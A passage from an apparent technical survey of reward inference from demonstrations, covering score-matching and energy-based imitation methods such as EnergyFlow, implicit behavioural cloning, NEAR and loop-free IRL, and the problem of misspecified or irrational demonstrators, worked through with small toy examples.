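at every noise level. The rotation in the example meets this condition, because it only moves actions around circles of equal density. A diffusion policy can therefore imitate an expert perfectly while its field is not the gradient of any reward.

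Training discourages such terms. Horvat and Pfister prove that the score-matching loss splits into the error of the gradient part plus the average squared size of r, so an ideal network would set r to zero. Real networks come close. Chao and colleagues measured asymmetry on a scale from 0 to 1 and found about 0.001 for an unconstrained network trained on a mixture of eight normal distributions, and 0.08 for one trained on spirals. In physics simulations, *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026) found a non-conservative part that was far smaller than in an untrained network but not zero.

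The direct remedy is to have the network output a single number, the energy, and differentiate it to get the score, which constrains the score to be a gradient. Researchers disagree about whether this constraint hurts performance. In tests by Chao and colleagues, constrained networks fitted the score slightly worse than unconstrained ones with the same number of parameters. Horvat and Pfister cite earlier work that found similar image quality with and without the constraint. *Give Me a Brake!* (Querol, Hayashi and Nagahara, 2026) explains when the constraint unavoidably worsens the fit. If the network knows the noise level, its target is a gradient at every level, so the constraint doesn't worsen the optimal fit. If the noise level is hidden, the target is an average of gradients across levels, and because the weights depend on the input, that average need not be a gradient.

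One can also repair the field after training by fitting the gradient of a scalar network to it. *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) does this with pre-trained diffusion models. Horvat and Pfister's result gives good reason to expect this to work. If the policy's samples are exact, the gradient part of its field is the true score, and a least-squares fit on the noised data recovers only that part.

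### EnergyFlow

Ji and colleagues build the constraint into the policy. Their method, EnergyFlow, starts from the network of Diffusion Policy, a widely used method that generates robot actions by removing noise step by step, and replaces the network's vector output with a single energy E(a,s). The energy also takes the noise level as an input, so the constraint is harmless at the optimum. The training loss contains the gradient of the energy, so training differentiates the energy twice, and they replace the network's activation functions with smooth ones for this reason. To generate an action, the robot starts from random noise and follows the energy downhill for 20 steps.

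EnergyFlow imitated the expert slightly better than Diffusion Policy, the method it builds on. On five simulated manipulation tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark, it succeeded in 93.8% of trials on average, compared with 91.2% for Diffusion Policy. On five tasks from Meta-World, the figures were 92.5% and 90.7%. More than half of each gap comes from a single task, which is hanging a tool on a frame in RoboMimic (84.2% against 77.2%) and fitting a nut on a peg in Meta-World (82.6% against 76.4%). The two methods share a backbone, so the comparison isolates the effect of the energy fairly well. EnergyFlow also kept more of its performance when Ji and colleagues moved the objects away from their usual starting positions.

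They attribute this robustness to a theorem about fields that are linear in a set of learned features. Their bound on the generalisation error grows with √d for unconstrained fields, where d is the number of action dimensions, and with L for conservative ones, where L limits the size of the features' derivatives across all action coordinates. If all the coordinates matter about equally, L also grows with √d, so the bound for conservative fields grows just as fast. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that the constraint helps.

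Ji and colleagues used the energy as a reward to train new agents on two RoboMimic tasks with soft actor-critic, an entropy-regularised algorithm. With the raw reward −E(a,s), the agents stopped improving early. They suggest that this reward encourages the agent to stay in common states, but E is an energy for actions given the state, so it contains no information about how common a state is. A simpler explanation is that the training loss depends only on the slope of E in the action, so it doesn't fix the constant of integration, which can differ from state to state. An agent that maximises −E would then seek out states where this constant happens to be low.

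Their remedy is to centre the energy in every state:

r̃(s,a) = (average of E(a′,s) over random actions a′) − E(a,s)

The random actions come from a standard normal distribution, and averaging over 16 of them is enough. Agents trained with this reward came close to the success rate of agents trained on a hand-designed dense reward, and adding a bonus for completing the task worked best.

The cart shows what centring does. Its energy is ½(a + s)² plus an offset, and the average over random actions is ½(1 + s²) plus the same offset. The centred reward is therefore

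r̃ = ½ + ½(s² − s′²),

where s′ = s + a is the next position. The offset has gone, and what remains is a payment for progress towards the origin. Ji and colleagues also say that centring rewards progress, and in this example they are right: the baseline is roughly what the cart would get by staying where it is.

However, the centred reward is neither the true reward nor a shaped version of it. Shaping it with Φ(s) = ½s² leaves ½ − ½(1 − γ)s′². With γ = 0.5 and α = 1, the best policy for this reward lands near the origin with variance 2, while the expert's variance is 1. With γ = 0.99 the variance would be 100, because the cart can drift away with little penalty and earn the reward again on its way back. Using log π itself as the reward would have reproduced the expert's policy exactly at any discount factor. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that an offset that depends only on the state can change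 the optimal policy, but the offset evidently did little harm in their experiments, where the agents learned in the same environment as the demonstrations.

### A bound that assumes the wrong kind of accuracy

Ji and colleagues bound how much an error in the score can distort the inferred preferences. If the learned score is within η of the true one for every action, the difference in energy between two actions a and a′ is wrong by at most η|a − a′|. They prove this by integrating the error along the straight line between the two actions.

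The theorem is correct, but training does not control η. Score matching reduces the average squared error over the expert's (noised) actions. This average can be tiny even if the error is large for actions the expert rarely takes. Ji and colleagues call the uniform bound mild because networks with bounded weights cannot change abruptly, but that only keeps the error finite, not necessarily small.

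The dial with settings around −4 and 4 is a good test because score matching barely detects how the expert divides its choices between two separate clusters. If the model gives the clusters equal weight instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the average squared error in the score is 0.0003, so a typical error is 0.017. If the error were at most 0.017 everywhere, the preference between the two centres, which are 8 units apart, would be wrong by at most 0.14. It is wrong by log 4 = 1.39. The largest score error, midway between the clusters, is 2.67. The theorem holds with η = 2.67, but it then allows a preference error of 21, which is too loose to tell us much about the choice between the clusters. The bound is informative for two actions in the same cluster, where the expert's data cover the whole line between them.

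### Fitting the same energy by contrast

Five years earlier, *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) fitted the same kind of energy by comparing actions instead of measuring slopes. For each demonstrated action, the method draws random counter-examples from the range of possible actions. The network is trained to identify the expert's action among these candidates, giving each a probability proportional to exp(−E(s,a)). The robot acts by searching for the action with the lowest energy.

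If the counter-examples are drawn uniformly, the probability that a candidate is the expert's action is π(a|s) divided by the sum of π over all the candidates. The best energy is therefore −log π(a|s) plus any function of the state, since adding the same number to every candidate's energy doesn't change these probabilities. For a maximum-entropy optimal expert, this is again the negative soft advantage divided by α, plus an unknown offset that depends only on the state.

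Uniform counter-examples and score matching have opposite weaknesses. Uniform counter-examples reach every cluster of actions, as the noise in noise-contrastive estimation can, so they show preferences between distant clusters. But they rarely fall close to the expert's action when actions have many dimensions. If the expert sets each of seven joints to within a tenth of its range, only one counter-example in ten million lands in that region. The rest are easy to reject, so they show little about the shape of the energy near the demonstrations, where score matching is accurate.

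Florence and colleagues reported that their energy-based policy performed much better than policies that predict an action directly by minimising squared error. On a real robot that had to push a block into a slot with 1 mm of clearance, the energy-based policy scored 83% and the direct one 7%. In a simple simulated task, it also worked with more dimensions than the direct policy, succeeding 95% of the time with up to 16. When Ji and colleagues ran implicit behavioural cloning on RoboMimic, however, it averaged only 22.4% and never succeeded on the two hardest tasks. Their version used a much simpler network than EnergyFlow, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

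Florence and colleagues did not need the offset because they chose the action of lowest energy, which requires only the ranking of actions within a state. Recovering a reward also requires finding the offset.

### Three stages without a loop

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, set out to recover the reward itself from recorded data, without alternating between a reward and a policy. They measure the expert's entropy relative to a reference policy π₀, such as a uniform one, so the identity becomes

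∇ log π(a|s) − ∇ log π₀(a|s) = ∇Q(s,a)/α.

The method has three stages:

1. Train a diffusion policy on the demonstrations, then fit a scalar network Q̂ whose gradient matches the policy's score. Estimate the soft value V̂ that belongs to Q̂.
2. Choose an offset b(s) for every state and add it to both functions.
3. Compute the reward as r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γV(s′) and fit a network to the results.

The last stage only rearranges the soft Bellman equation, so it adds no assumptions. The first stage has some weak points. V̂(s) is α times the log of the average of exp(Q̂(s,a)/α) over actions from π₀. Chen and colleagues estimate it by finding the v that minimises the average of exp(z) − z − 1, where z = (Q̂(s,a) − v)/α. The derivative is zero when the average of exp(z) is 1, which makes v equal to V̂(s). But the average of exp(Q̂(s,a)/α) is a partition function, which score matching was meant to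 avoid. If the expert's actions are precise and π₀ is uniform, a few rare samples dominate this average.

Q̂ also doesn't take the noise level as an input, although Chen and colleagues fit it to scores at randomly chosen levels. According to Querol and colleagues, the target need not be a gradient in this situation. Keeping the noise low reduces the problem. In the smallest of three mazes, agents trained on the learned reward succeeded 98% of the time with the default noise and 68% with eight times as much.

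The first stage also has a term that requires each demonstrated action to have a higher Q̂ than slightly altered versions of it, by a fixed margin. A maximum-entropy optimal expert would not satisfy this, since it often takes actions that are a little worse than their neighbours. But the term matters in practice, as the success rate in the small maze was 98% with a margin of 1 and about 60% with a margin of 0.5 or 2.

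Chen and colleagues tested the method on three mazes, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand that turns a pen, and Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The rank correlation between the learned and the true reward averaged 0.85 over the six tasks, compared with 0.76 for the best competing method and 0.74 for adversarial IRL. Including the time to train the diffusion policy, the method was roughly two to three times as fast as the fastest competing method on each task. With its default settings, it had success rates of only 39% and 31% in the larger mazes, so a high correlation did not guarantee a competent agent.

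### Where the offset comes from

These correlations are surprising, because the demonstrations do not determine the offset. For any b, the third stage returns a reward under which the expert is maximum-entropy optimal, as the theorem of Cao and colleagues guarantees. The second stage must therefore choose among these rewards on other grounds. Chen and colleagues choose b to minimise the average square of

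Q̂(s,a) + b(s) − γ(V̂(s′) + b(s′)),

together with a small penalty on b² and a term that sets Q to zero in absorbing states, those the agent can never leave, such as a completed task. They describe the first term as enforcing consistency with the dynamics. But the expression inside the square is the reward itself, and it is consistent with the dynamics whatever b is. Minimising its square is a preference for small rewards.

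The two-state example has no absorbing states, so it shows what this preference does alone. Its actions are discrete and have no gradient, so suppose the first stage has somehow found the soft advantage exactly. The remaining unknown is d, the amount by which the soft value of B exceeds that of A. Under the expert's policy, the current state and the next state are each B with probability 0.8, independently of each other. After adding the best constant, the average square of the reward is

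0.16 × [(log 4 − d/2)² + d²].

The factor 0.16 is 0.8 × 0.2, the variance of an event with probability 0.8. The table gives the result for three rewards. The last two columns show each reward's rank correlation, over the expert's steps, with two versions of the true reward. The first is given for being in B at the start of a step, as in the example, and the second for arriving in B.

| Reward | d | Average square | Correlation, paid for being in B | Correlation, paid for arriving in B |
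|---|---|---|---|---|
| log π | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest average square | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| True reward | 2.77 | 1.23 | 1 | 0 |

A preference for small rewards strongly favours log π, whose average square is 0.31, over the true reward, whose average square is 1.23. The reward with the smallest average square has d = 0.55. IQ-Learn approaches this same reward as its penalty vanishes, and the reward fails when the two actions swap effects. Chen and colleagues also use data from the reference policy to fit the offset, but that does not help here. With equally long records from the expert and from a coin-tossing agent, which is in B half the time in the long run, the average squares are 0.44 for log π and 1.75 for the true reward.

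### Why tasks with a goal may be kinder

An absorbing state supplies one piece of real information, that its value is zero. This fixes the overall level of the reward, which matters when episodes can end. The ablation by Chen and colleagues fits this explanation. Agents did worse when the researchers left out the offset, although in an environment without end states every offset gives the same optimal policy. (An offset that makes the rewards smaller and smoother could also simply make them easier to learn from.)

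Knowing the value of the absorbing states is not enough to find the true reward. Under the reward α log(π/π₀), every soft value is zero, so this reward also satisfies the condition that absorbing states have zero value.

The timing of rewards in goal tasks also helps the correlation. In the formulation of Chen and colleagues, an absorbing state gives no reward, so any reward for reaching a goal has to come on the step that enters it. The expert favours that step, so the soft advantage and the reward tend to be high together. In the last two columns of the table, a reward of 1.39 for arriving in B produces the same policy as a reward of 2.77 for being there, since the two differ only by potential shaping. Yet log π correlates perfectly with the first and not at all with the second, and the correlation for the reward whose average square is smallest rises from 0.55 to 0.81. A correlation of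 0.85 on goal tasks may therefore be due in large part to when the benchmarks give their rewards.

The choice of reference policy π₀ also affects the result. Chen and colleagues compared a uniform reference policy with a Gaussian one on three simulated robots. The uniform policy gave a higher return on a swimming robot (285 versus 208), while the Gaussian policy gave a higher return on a hopping robot (3,868 versus 3,414). They note that separating an unknown reference policy from the reward requires assumptions beyond the demonstrations.

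Their other tests provide little evidence about the offset, because in the mazes and the kitchen they trained a new agent on the learned reward and ran it in the original environment, where rewards that differ only by shaping have the same optimal policies. Moving a wall in the maze, as Fu and colleagues did for adversarial IRL, would show whether the second stage had found the right comparison between states.

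## Using the density of expert behaviour as a reward

Integrating the score of the expert's action distribution gives log π(a|s) up to an unknown constant in each state. A learner can avoid these separate constants by modelling states and actions together. The score of the occupancy measure ρ includes gradients with respect to both the state and the action, so integrating it gives log ρ(s,a) up to a single constant. We can use this function to compare states, but only by how often the expert visits them.

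Liu and colleagues proposed using log ρ as a reward, in a method they call energy-based imitation learning. It has three steps:

1. Fit an energy E(s,a) to the demonstrated state–action pairs by denoising score matching.
2. Freeze the energy and use −E, shifted and scaled, as the reward.
3. Train a policy on this reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.

The reward stays fixed while the agent learns, unlike in adversarial training. The method also never needs Z, since log Z adds the same amount to the reward at every step. Adding a constant affects what the agent learns only if the agent can end the episode, for example by falling over. Liu and colleagues chose different constant shifts for different sets of tasks, so some of what their agents learned may have come from the shift rather than the demonstrations.

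### The claim of equivalence

Liu and colleagues describe their method and maximum-entropy IRL as "two sides of the same coin". Their argument begins with imitation as the matching of occupancy measures. Let ρ be the learner's and ρ_E the expert's. Substituting ρ_E = exp(−E)/Z into the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives

KL(ρ, ρ_E) = (average of E under ρ) − H(ρ) − S(ρ) + log Z.

Here H(ρ) is the entropy of the learner's policy, averaged over the states it visits, and S(ρ) = −Σ ρ(s) log ρ(s) is the entropy of the distribution of those states. Liu and colleagues drop S(ρ), which leaves an upper bound on the divergence because S(ρ) cannot be negative when the states are discrete. Minimising this bound is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with −E as the reward.

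The other half of the argument uses the trajectory model of maximum-entropy IRL. Under this model, the divergence of the learner's trajectories from the expert's equals a constant minus the sum of the learner's expected reward and policy entropy. Minimising this divergence is therefore also maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, with the reward that IRL inferred. Liu and colleagues call the two methods equivalent in the sense that both end with this kind of problem.

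The trajectory half of the argument is sound for deterministic transitions. But two problems of the same kind have the same solution only if their rewards lead to the same policy, which is generally no longer true once S(ρ) is dropped. The frozen reward is log π(a|s) + log ρ_E(s). The first term alone would reproduce the expert. The second adds a bonus for states the expert visits often, and this bonus is generally not a shaping term, so it changes the optimal policy. If the expert visits all states equally often, the bonus is constant and does no harm.

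With continuous states, the remaining expression may not even be an upper bound, because the entropy of a density can be negative. For example, a normally distributed position with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an entropy of −0.88.

### Eight times out of nine

The two-state example shows the size of the error. Its occupancy measure is 0.64 for staying in B, 0.04 for staying in A and 0.16 for each of the other two pairs. Take the logarithms of these numbers as the reward, and write x for exp V(A) and y for exp V(B). The soft Bellman equations become

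x = 0.04√x + 0.16√y

y = 0.16√x + 0.64√y

and their solution has y = 4x. In A, the odds of going rather than staying are 0.16√y to 0.04√x, or 8 to 1. In B, the odds of staying are also 8 to 1. The agent therefore heads for B with probability 8/9, whereas the expert does so with probability 4/5.

The upper bound on the divergence is 0.50 for the expert's policy and 0.47 for the new one, so an agent that minimises the bound moves away from the expert, and the true divergence rises from 0 to 0.03. The distortion grows with the discount factor γ. If γ were close to 1 and the expert behaved the same way, the agent would head for B about 16 times out of 17.

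The same thing happens with the cart on a line, whose expert jumps to the origin with an error of variance 1. If the cart's starting position has the same distribution, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning on log ρ gives a policy that also aims for the origin, but with an error of variance 2/3.

Liu and colleagues saw this pattern in their first experiment. An agent moved along a line, and the expert's steps averaged 0.25 in the first half and 0.75 in the second. The learned policy had nearly the right mean but less variance than the expert. They considered the lower variance a good property, reasoning that optimal policies are usually deterministic. The missing entropy could also explain it, though the scale of the reward matters too. In the two-state example, multiplying log ρ by 5 turns odds of 8 to 1 into about 33,000 to 1. Liu and colleagues used a reward scale of 1 on the line, but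 between 1 and 1,000 in their simulated control tasks.

Dropping S(ρ) can also make the learner less decisive. If the two-state expert always started in A, it would spend only 0.4 of its discounted time in B. The frozen reward would be higher in A, and the agent would head for B with probability 0.77.

### Restoring the missing entropy

The exact identity keeps the entropy of the states:

(average of log ρ_E under ρ) + H(ρ) + S(ρ) = −KL(ρ, ρ_E)

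An agent that maximises the left-hand side matches the expert's occupancy measure. *Imitation with Neural Density Models* (Kim, Jindal and colleagues, 2020) builds a method on this identity. S(ρ) depends on the learner's own visits, which can only be estimated from samples, so the method maximises a lower bound on H(ρ) + S(ρ) instead. The bound contains 1 + γ times the policy entropy and a term for the mutual information between consecutive states. The factor is 1 + γ because a random action also makes the next state random, one step later.

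In the two-state example, the expert's next state does not depend on its current one, so the mutual information is zero. Weighting the policy entropy by 1.5 instead of 1 restores the odds to 4 to 1 and the cart's variance to 1. Both results are exact only if the expert visits states in the same proportions at every step. Otherwise the bound is loose and the correction is approximate.

A simpler fix is to subtract log ρ_E(s) from the reward, which leaves log π. Ji and colleagues define their energy over actions given the state, so it never contains that term. But Kim and colleagues point out that extracting the policy from an estimate of ρ is another form of behavioural cloning and has the same compounding errors.

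With one demonstration per robot and an energy fitted by score matching, their method came close to the expert's score or exceeded it on all five simulated robots. On the humanoid it scored 5,305, compared with 5,417 for the expert and 204 for GAIL. A second version, with a different density model, failed on the four-legged robot, scoring 555 compared with 4,293 for the first version. Its density model had false peaks, and reinforcement learning drove the policy towards them. Any frozen reward carries this risk, because nothing corrects it once the agent starts to exploit it.

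Kim and colleagues also varied the weight on the mutual information. With almost no weight on it, their simulated cheetah ran faster than the expert, scoring 5,697 against 4,142, but its choice of actions was further from the expert's than with a moderate weight. The two-state agent similarly outscores the expert, earning 2.34 per unit of discounted time under the true reward against the expert's 2.22, because it takes the expert's usual action more consistently. The cheetah experiment is not a clean test of the missing term, because the software tuned the weight on policy entropy automatically.

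### The first experiments

Liu and colleagues tested energy-based imitation learning with four demonstrations per task. The table compares some of their scores with those of two adversarial methods.

| Task and expert | Energy-based | GAIL | AIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, suboptimal | 1,041 | 1,673 | 127 | 1,407 |
| Walker, suboptimal | 2,335 | 329 | 216 | 2,637 |
| Hopper, optimal | 2,402 | 3,118 | 3,399 | 3,286 |
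| Walker, optimal | 3,027 | 4,093 | 3,987 | 4,807 |
| Lunar lander, optimal | 238 | −86 | −66 | 255 |

With suboptimal experts, the energy-based method scored highest on four of five tasks. On one of them, balancing a double pendulum, it scored 8,988 and the expert 6,129. An agent that concentrates on the expert's most common behaviour may leave out some of the expert's mistakes.

With optimal experts, the adversarial methods did clearly better on Hopper and Walker. The two comparisons also differed in which policies Liu and colleagues reported. With suboptimal experts, they reported the policies at the end of training, and observed that the adversarial methods could do well during training and then fail to converge. With optimal experts, they reported each method's best saved policy, which removes much of the penalty for instability. They attributed the remaining gap to their energy model,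 a plain network without further regularisation.

They also found that a half-trained energy network sometimes produced better agents than a fully trained one. An accurate density is almost flat far from the demonstrations, so a new agent there has little to guide it. A half-trained network gives a smoother density that rises towards the demonstrations from further away.

### Starting with a blurred density

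Diwan, Urain and colleagues produced this smoothing deliberately. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* trains an energy function at 50 noise levels and uses it as the reward for a simulated humanoid learning from motion-capture recordings. The recordings contain no actions, so the energy function scores pairs of consecutive states. Training begins with the reward for the highest noise level. It moves to the next lower level when the agent's average return has risen by a set percentage, and moves back if the return drops.

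A single network computes one energy for each transition, and the reward for noise level σ is that energy divided by σ. Every level therefore ranks transitions in the same order, and lowering the noise only increases the differences between them. That may be why the noise schedule made little difference for walking and running. On a harder task, standing on one leg in a crane pose, the agent's average pose error was 0.94 with the schedule and 1.38 with a fixed noise level, but the fixed-noise runs varied widely.

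Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with adversarial motion priors, a method that trains a discriminator on state transitions. The two methods had equal pose errors for walking (0.51) and nearly equal errors for running (0.62 for NEAR, 0.65 for the adversarial method). NEAR matched the expert's smoothness more closely on four of six motions. It did worse when it had only one recording, with an error of 0.66 on a mummy-style walk, compared with 0.41 for the adversarial method. A single clip provides little data for estimating a density, whereas a discriminator only has to distinguish the agent's motion from the clip.

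### Comparing the learner's score with the expert's

A more recent kind of frozen reward uses a diffusion model directly. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) describes one such method, Score-Matching Motion Priors. The method adds noise to the agent's motion at several fixed levels, uses a frozen model of human motion to predict that noise, and rewards the agent more when the prediction is more accurate.

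In the cart example, this reward has the same gap as log ρ. Suppose the learner also aims for the origin, but with variance v, and the added noise has σ = 1. A model trained on the expert's positions then has an average squared error of (1 + v)/4 on the learner's positions. The error is 0.5 for an exact copy of the expert (v = 1) and 0.25 for a cart that always stops at the origin (v = 0), so without an entropy bonus the best policy has no variance.

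Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusing States and Matching Scores*, avoid this by training a second model on the learner's own states and subtracting its error. For the cart, the second model's error is v/(1 + v), and the difference is

(1 + v)/4 − v/(1 + v) = (1 − v)²/(4(1 + v)),

which is zero only at v = 1. In general, the difference equals the average squared gap between the learner's score and the expert's, once both have the same noise added. The second model's error therefore does the work of the missing entropy. It is large when the learner's states are spread out, and subtracting it rewards that spread.

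The algorithm fits the expert's score once. Then, in each round, it fits a second score model to the states from all the learner's earlier policies and trains a new policy to make the difference in error between the two models small. The reward now changes between rounds, and training is again formally a game, in which the policy minimises a quantity that the second model maximises. Unlike a GAN's discriminator, the second model only has to solve a least-squares regression, which makes it much easier to train.

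Wu and colleagues prove that the learner's loss relative to the expert grows at most linearly with the horizon, so errors do not compound as they can in cloning. If either the expert's or the learner's total cost hardly varies between runs, the bound also shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of expert states, compared with 1/√n for earlier methods of similar generality. The theorem assumes that the networks can represent the score of every policy the learner might try.

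The experiments covered six simulated control tasks, with five demonstrations each and no recorded actions. The method matched the expert and outperformed every competing method on five of the tasks. In tests with varying amounts of data for a walking humanoid, it came close to the expert with 5,000 recorded states, while an adversarial method using the same reinforcement learning algorithm needed 25,000. None of the competing methods used a frozen density, so the experiments do not show how much of the improvement comes from including the learner's own score.

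### Common behaviour and intended behaviour

Even a perfect density estimate measures how common a behaviour is among experts, not what the experts were trying to achieve. The two are easy to confuse in the two-state example because the expert likes B and is usually there. The table shows how often a maximum-entropy agent heads for B under different rewards, in the original world and after the two actions swap effects.

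| Reward | Original world | Swapped world |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| log π(a\|s) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| log ρ(s,a) | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| log ρ(s,s′) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| log ρ(s) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The last two rewards transfer because they contain no actions. This is an advantage of learning from states alone, but it depends on where the expert started. If the expert had always started in A, it would have spent more of its discounted time there than in B. An agent trained on log ρ(s) would then head for B only 45% of the time, even though the expert's preference for B would be just as strong as before.

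Density also contains little information about progress. Liu and colleagues drew a path of 4,000 points across a plane and trained an agent with the density of those points as its reward. Every part of the path was equally rewarding, so the agent moved back and forth near the start until they added a bonus for moving forward. The density of pairs of consecutive states indicates a direction only if the expert rarely reverses. Diwan and colleagues report that their agents tend to settle into poor behaviour when the recordings contain each transition equally often in both directions.

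Researchers in robotics now often use such rewards only for the style of a movement, and add a separate reward for the task. Diwan and colleagues gave the two rewards equal weight when training their humanoid to reach a target. Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *FMP*, point out that a well-formed tennis swing at the wrong time is natural but does not land the ball at the target. They therefore give their frozen model of human motion the hitting target and the time until contact as inputs. The model turns the robot's last 0.2 seconds of movement into a similar human movement that suits those inputs, and the reward is higher the closer the robot's movement was to the model's version. With this reward and a task reward around the moment of contact, a single policy learned both forehand and backhand strokes. It did not learn both when trained with the task reward alone, or with a model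 of human motion that lacked the information about the ball.

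## When the demonstrator is not maximum-entropy optimal

Inferring a reward from an expert's choices assumes that the recorded actions come from some fixed policy and that this policy is maximum-entropy optimal for some reward. The first assumption is enough to fit a model to the recorded actions, but we also need the second to interpret α log π(a|s) as a soft advantage. People misjudge odds, act on habit and give in to temptation, so they don't satisfy the second assumption exactly.

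*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) points out that every policy that gives each action a positive probability is maximum-entropy optimal for some reward. A learner that allows any reward will therefore always find one that makes such a demonstrator look optimal, so a good fit is no evidence of optimality.

Suppose a random number generator picks the buttons in the two-state example, pressing "go" in A and "stay" in B four times out of five. The generator has no preferences, but its record looks just like the expert's. A learner limited to state-only rewards would fit this record perfectly and infer a bonus of 2.77 for B. If the two actions swapped effects, the generator would still press the same buttons, and no state-only reward would fit both records. The reward log π would fit both, so a learner that allows rewards for actions would infer a preference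 for pressing those buttons.

### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns rewards into policies. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. Maximum-entropy IRL fixes the planner in advance and solves for R. If the planner is unknown, every reward fits, because one possible planner returns π for any reward.

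Armstrong and Mindermann work with deterministic policies, but their examples also apply to the two-state expert with its entropy bonus. All five pairs in this table produce exactly the expert's behaviour.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises reward plus entropy | 0 in A, 2.77 in B |
| Minimises reward minus entropy | 0 in A, −2.77 in B |
| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Maximises reward plus entropy for the current step only | log π |
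| Minimises reward minus entropy for the current step only | −log π |

The top two rows describe a person who likes B and pursues it sensibly, and a person who dislikes B and gets every decision backwards. Both head for B with probability 0.8. They would still act identically if the actions swapped effects or the discount factor changed, because minimising −r is the same problem as maximising r. A second environment can remove the ambiguity between rewards when the model of the expert is correct, but it cannot remove the ambiguity between these two people.

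The mistake could lead to a large loss for the person if a helper takes over the controls. The share of discounted time in B ranges from 0.4 to 0.9, depending on the policy. If the person likes B and the helper avoids it, the person loses 0.5 × 2.77 = 1.39 per unit of discounted time, and the loss is the same if the person dislikes B and the helper seeks it out. The helper minimizes its worst-case loss by tossing a coin at every step, which gives a share of 0.65 and a loss of 0.69 in either case. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy the helper follows, there is some reward for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

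### Whether simplicity picks the right pair

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair (p, R) by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Applying p to R gives π, so a short addition turns a program for any fitting pair into a program for π. A short addition also turns a program for π into a program for any of the last three pairs in the table. Those pairs are therefore almost as simple as any fitting pair can be.

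Asking only for a simple reward, or only for a simple planner, doesn't help, because the third pair has the simplest possible reward and the fourth has a very simple planner. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that penalising long computations doesn't solve the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the right pair is longer than the degenerate ones. They argue that a real planner would have to specify a great deal of detail, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, between cultures and even with their own earlier judgements, so labelling the errors seems to require information that π does not contain.

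This argument is weaker than the proof. If behaviour comes from goals and an imperfect way of pursuing them, the shortest program for the behaviour may contain both, even if that program is long. Similar reasoning would cast doubt on finding the laws of physics by preferring simple theories, since we can split a list of all past events into "laws" and "initial conditions" in equally silly ways. The comparison with physics depends on human brains containing something like a reward, which they may not.

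The reversed pair in the second row is harder to dismiss, because it differs from the right one by only two minus signs. If those signs add five bits to the program, and each extra bit halves a program's prior probability, the right pair is favoured by 32 to 1. But that ratio depends on the programming language rather than the person, and no observation of the person's behaviour will change it.

### What can settle the question

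Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about the reward or planner that cannot come from observing behaviour. In the two-state example, a weak assumption is enough to fix the sign if the reward depends only on the state. If we assume that people get what they want more often than they would by tossing a coin, we can infer that this person prefers B, but not by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, and infer that people must share assumptions of this kind.

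Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a full house, which he can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. She may want the money and have worked out that he is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident play that he does hold them. Both explanations fit her call, although the two rewards are exact opposites in this hand. We could tell them apart if we could identify in her brain whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner.

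We could also ask Alice what she wants. Her answer is also behaviour, so a planner that reverses her choices could reverse her answers too. But assuming that people usually mean what they say is a much weaker assumption than assuming that they play poker optimally.

Another approach is to build known errors into the planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list methods for people who are sensitive to risk and for people whose discounting is closer to hyperbolic than exponential, who may change their minds as a temptation approaches. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the errors from data in 2019 and found it difficult without prior knowledge of them.

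Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), tested how much reward inference depends on knowing what kind of errors a person makes. They simulated people with various irrationalities in randomly generated environments and a driving task. They inferred each person's reward once with the correct model of that person and once with a standard model of noisy optimality. Using the wrong model harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. With the right model, some irrational people revealed more about their rewards than an optimal person would, because their behaviour can depend on details of the reward that don't affect an optimal person's choices.

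### A wrong discount factor

A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the wrong reward even when the demonstrator is maximum-entropy optimal. In the two-state example with a state-only reward, the log-odds of heading for B equal the discount factor times the difference in reward between B and A. The learner therefore infers a difference of log 4 divided by the discount factor it assumes.

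| Assumed discount factor | Inferred bonus for B |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.86 |
| 0.5 (true) | 2.77 |
| 0.9 | 1.54 |

B is the better state in every row, but the size of its bonus changes. An agent that plans with a bonus of 1.54 and the true discount factor heads for B 68% of the time instead of 80%.

When rewards arrive at different times, the learned reward can also rank outcomes in the wrong order. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.5 chooses between a snack worth 1 now and a meal worth 1.5 one step later. With α = 1, the log-odds of choosing the snack are 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25, so the person chooses it 56% of the time. A learner that is given the snack's value but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 solves 1 − 0.9x = 0.25 and estimates the meal's value as 0.83. It therefore ranks the snack above the meal, although the person values the meal more and chooses the snack more often only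 because of impatience.

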